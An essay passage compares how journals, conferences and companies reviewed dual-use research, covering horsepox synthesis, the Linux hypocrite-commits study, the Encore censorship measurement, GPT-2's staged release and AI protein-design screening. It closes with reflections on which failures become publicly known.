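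The committee considered whether the paper could help someone make smallpox and decided unanimously that the methods were already known and that the benefits, especially for vaccines, outweighed the risks. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist, disputed both points in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018). He argued that the team had solved several new problems, since the horsepox genome is far larger than those of the viruses the committee used for comparison. He also thought a new vaccine was unnecessary, because the US already stockpiled a safer one and had signed a contract worth up to $532 million for more.

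McFadden told NPR that people who build genomes professionally would call the technical advance minor. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist, disagreed: "There are things in this paper that I wouldn't know how to do." The committee could have asked someone like Endy before it decided.

But a security specialist might not have changed the decision. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall judged that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of attacker. Noyce and Evans made a similar argument. The committee's vote might have depended on whether its specialist was Koblentz or DiEuliis.

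The committee seems to have missed a more basic point about the benefits, which is that researchers could have obtained natural horsepox instead of synthesising it. The paper described the only known natural specimen as "unavailable for investigation", but NPR found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a specimen and would have supplied it for research. Evans had known about it since 2014 but worried that old restrictions on its use might interfere with a commercial vaccine. The head of the company that funded the project said he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known. A public health official on the committee might have thought to call the CDC. The virus had already been synthesised, but the committee could have judged the benefits of publishing the work more accurately.

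Outsiders wrote to the journal before publication, in one case asking it to hold back some details to allow time for a wider discussion. Ron Atlas, a microbiologist on the committee, didn't see the letters until a few days before the paper came out, but he doubted they would have changed his mind. Even rejecting the paper might have achieved little, because the company's head said a patent application would have made the work public anyway.

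The dispute led to more proposals than reforms. Koblentz (2018) argued in *A critical analysis of the scientific and commercial rationales* that an independent, multidisciplinary group should have weighed the benefits beforehand. Inglesby wanted PLOS ONE to publish its committee's deliberations so that others could learn from them. Inglesby and Arturo Casadevall, who had sat on NSABB during the bird flu dispute, called for a national board that editors could consult.

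### One comment in four reviews

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip hidden flaws into open-source software, to which anyone can propose changes. They sent deliberately faulty changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without telling them about the experiment. The developers accepted none of the faulty changes. The 2021 IEEE S&P conference accepted the paper, which is known for the phrase "hypocrite commits".

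Four members of the programme committee reviewed the paper. Two recommended acceptance and two weak acceptance, which put it in the top 5% of submissions. IEEE S&P (2021) later disclosed that one reviewer had briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern but nobody had pursued it. Because all four wanted to accept the paper, the committee did not discuss it at its online meeting, which would have been the best opportunity for someone to pick up the comment.

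People outside the committee objected in November 2020, after the authors posted the abstract on Twitter. Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues then wrote to ask the conference to reconsider. The four signatories were a security engineer for a version of Linux, an engineering professor, the head of a privacy research group and the head of a university security institute. Most of them could have served on the programme committee, so to see the problem the conference needed someone who would take the kernel developers' side rather than someone from another discipline.

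The programme chairs asked the authors to consult their university's institutional review board. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. The programme committee later found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. IEEE S&P also admitted that it was a mistake to seek the board's opinion after the experiment was over.

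In April 2021 another project from the same research group angered the kernel developers, and the full programme committee investigated the paper. After more than 170 recorded exchanges, the committee concluded that the study had broken accepted ethical guidelines and that its experiments did not provide convincing evidence for the paper's main claims. Four specialists had missed the weak evidence as well, perhaps because conference reviewers don't have to inspect the code.

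The authors withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it. Wu and Lu (2021) apologised for studying the developers and wasting their effort without their knowledge. Eighty-five developers helped recheck the university's earlier contributions to Linux, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). The Linux Foundation's advisory board recommended a guide for researchers who work with kernel developers, and IEEE S&P set up its ethics committee.

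### People who never knew they were involved

Encore, the censorship study that the networking conference SIGCOMM published in 2015 with a critical statement, involved far more people. A website owner added a line of code to a page, which made each visitor's browser invisibly try to load something from a site that a government might be blocking. Burnett and Feamster (2015) report measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including China and Iran. The visitors had not agreed to take part, and those in repressive countries could appear to have looked for a banned site.

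The team started collecting measurements in March 2014, using a list of more than 300 web addresses. Soon afterwards Ben Zevenbergen, then a graduate student, contacted the team about the danger to users, according to Bit by Bit, a book on social research. By 5 May the team had cut the list to a few sites. The published results cover only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which people's browsers often contact anyway when they load other pages.

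Zevenbergen's questions had more effect on the study than any formal review. Review boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton never formally reviewed Encore because they decided it was not human-subjects research. The SIGCOMM committee still gave weight to the boards' responses, and said in its statement that it would have rejected the paper unread if the authors had not approached their boards or if the boards had found the research unethical. In both this case and the Linux one, a conference took some reassurance from a board that had only decided the study was outside its remit.

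The SIGCOMM committee had noticed the main problems itself. In *No Encore for Encore?*, Narayanan and Zevenbergen list its three objections: the browser requests did not reflect what users meant to do, users might face punishment where courts offered little protection, and most people affected by censorship would probably not consent. Burnett and Feamster replied that explaining the technique to users around the world was impractical, and that asking for consent could increase users' risk because they could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the requests.

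Judging that argument requires knowing how particular governments treat people who visit banned sites. Narayanan and Zevenbergen point out that programme committees rarely include ethicists, but an ethicist might not know this either. They quote Roger Dingledine, who leads the Tor anonymity project, as saying there is "little reprisal against passive consumers of information". A lawyer who had defended internet users in Iran could have told the committee whether that was true there.

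Most of this harm, if there was any, would have happened during the research. The team limited itself to Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, but it also released its software, which another group could use with a longer and riskier list of sites.

### The harms OpenAI predicted

The people who decided how to release GPT-2 worried about misuse from the start. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. Policy specialists as well as machine-learning researchers helped write the announcement. They predicted that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. Some AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and keeping a useful model from academics.

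OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime it worked with four outside groups, each of which studied a different question:

- Cornell University studied whether people found the model's writing believable.
- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use it.
- The University of Oregon looked for bias in its output.
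- The University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect text from retrained versions.

These partners made the later decisions partly cross-domain, but OpenAI chose them after it had decided to withhold the full model, and they did not vote on its release. In the Cornell study, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. The small difference suggested that releasing the full model would add little danger. The Middlebury researchers found that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for their own ideologies.

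When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This was weak reassurance, because OpenAI could not see what people did with a model they had downloaded. Withholding the model had also become less useful, because two Brown University graduates had released their own copy of the full-sized model in August. Their release is an example of the least cautious group deciding for everyone.

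OpenAI gave a fuller account in 2022, after it had run later models on its own servers and could watch how people used them. It had expected disinformation to be a major problem, but some of the misuse it found was unexpected, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. It had listed spam as a danger in 2019, so the surprise was partly what the spam advertised. An online forum moderator might have predicted both kinds of misuse, and would have been a useful addition to a group of policy researchers and terrorism experts.

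### A weakness repaired before publication

Microsoft researchers and others followed a more careful process before publishing their protein-design paper in *Science* in October 2025. In late 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, the Microsoft team found a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. According to a Microsoft podcast, the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience agreed to help test it. Companies, biosecurity organisations and officials then worked on repairs in secret for ten months. They borrowed this approach from computer security and disclosed the problem only after suppliers had widely adopted the repairs.

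*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) had twelve authors with mixed backgrounds. Bruce Wittmann had moved from chemistry and synthetic biology into AI, Tessa Alexanian had been a laboratory automation engineer, and James Diggans had studied computer science and microbiology before working with the US biodefence community. The team could see how the weakness arose and who would have to fix it.

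Government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts then advised on what to publish. They disagreed, and the result was the managed access described earlier. Microsoft explains how it works:

1. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science holds the data and code in several tiers, according to how hazardous they are.
2. Scientists who want access state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do.
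3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.
4. Successful applicants sign an agreement, which includes a promise of secrecy, before they receive anything.

The arrangement also has rules for making material public once the risk falls, and for passing it to another organisation if the nonprofit closes. Microsoft gave the nonprofit an endowment to pay for this. NSABB had wanted something similar for the bird flu papers in 2012, but no agency would run it. The Microsoft team had years to find a willing host, whereas NSABB had a few months and the manuscripts were already finished.

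*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) later tested the design tools in the laboratory on harmless proteins. In these tests, the tools could not yet reliably produce a version that both worked and escaped detection. The danger was therefore less immediate than the computer results might have suggested, at least with the tools of that time. Several researchers worked on both studies, so an independent test would still be useful. Even if the first warning was somewhat overstated, the precautions hinder legitimate scientists little, because most of the work is public and they can apply for the rest.

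The idea may spread from data to software. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes that developers base access to each tool on its risk. How well either system works will depend on whether its reviewers can recognise dishonest applicants and how many honest ones they turn away.

### Where each review went wrong

| Case | Who raised the problem first | What went wrong |
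|---|---|---|
| Toxicity software | Organisers of a weapons conference | Nobody referred the earlier models for review |
| Horsepox | The authors and the journal's committee both knew of it | The committee relied on its own field and saw outside objections late |
| Hypocrite commits | One of four reviewers | Nobody pursued the comment, and no kernel developer took part |
| Encore | A graduate student | The authors acted on part of the concern, but nobody represented the users |
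| GPT-2 | OpenAI | OpenAI did not foresee some kinds of misuse |
| Protein design | The authors | No clear failure so far |

In only one of the six cases, it seems, nobody involved noticed the main problem until an outsider asked about it. In the horsepox, Linux and Encore cases, somebody had raised the central concern before the paper appeared in print. Outside members could still have helped by giving the concern more weight, or by supplying a missing fact, such as that the CDC had a specimen. But a committee with no procedure for following up comments can overlook an outsider's as easily as anyone else's.

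Representing affected people is also different from mixing disciplines. A kernel developer may have the same degree as a security researcher, and a panel with both a philosopher and a virologist may know nobody among the people at risk. A conference's review panel could meet every definition of cross-domain and still include nobody to speak for Encore's users.

### The cases nobody hears about

These six cases can show how a review fails but not how often, because most of them became known through complaints. There is usually no news story or case history when an editor quietly persuades an author to remove a dangerous paragraph, or when every reviewer misses a hazard and nobody misuses the paper.

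Encore almost became one of these invisible cases. Its authors had submitted it to two other conferences before SIGCOMM, and the first was so sceptical that they went back to their review board. If they had given up then, the first conference might have quietly succeeded in stopping the paper, and no one would be discussing Encore today. Similarly, the toxicity software might never have come up if the Swiss laboratory had invited a different company.

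The selection could also easily make mixed panels look better than they are. Suppose specialist panels and mixed panels each review 100 hazardous papers, and each kind wrongly approves ten. Critics from other fields expose five of the specialist panels' mistakes but only one of the mixed panels', because many of the people who would have complained were on the mixed panels or trust those who were. The public record would then contain five failures by specialist panels and one by a mixed panel, even though the two kinds were equally good.

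Some groups are also better placed to complain than others. The kernel developers had mailing lists, reporters who followed their work and the power to reject the university's code. Most of Encore's users probably never learned that they had taken part. A list of known cases will therefore overrepresent harm to organised and well-connected people.

Companies are more likely to publicise cases in which they were cautious, as OpenAI and Microsoft both did, than releases they approved carelessly.

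A fairer study would start with the disputed papers and match each to several undisputed ones from the same journal or conference and the same year. Specialists from different fields would look for hazards in all of them without knowing which had been disputed. Researchers could then check who had reviewed each paper and whether mixed panels had missed fewer hazards. Journals and conferences would have to share their confidential records, including those for papers they rejected.
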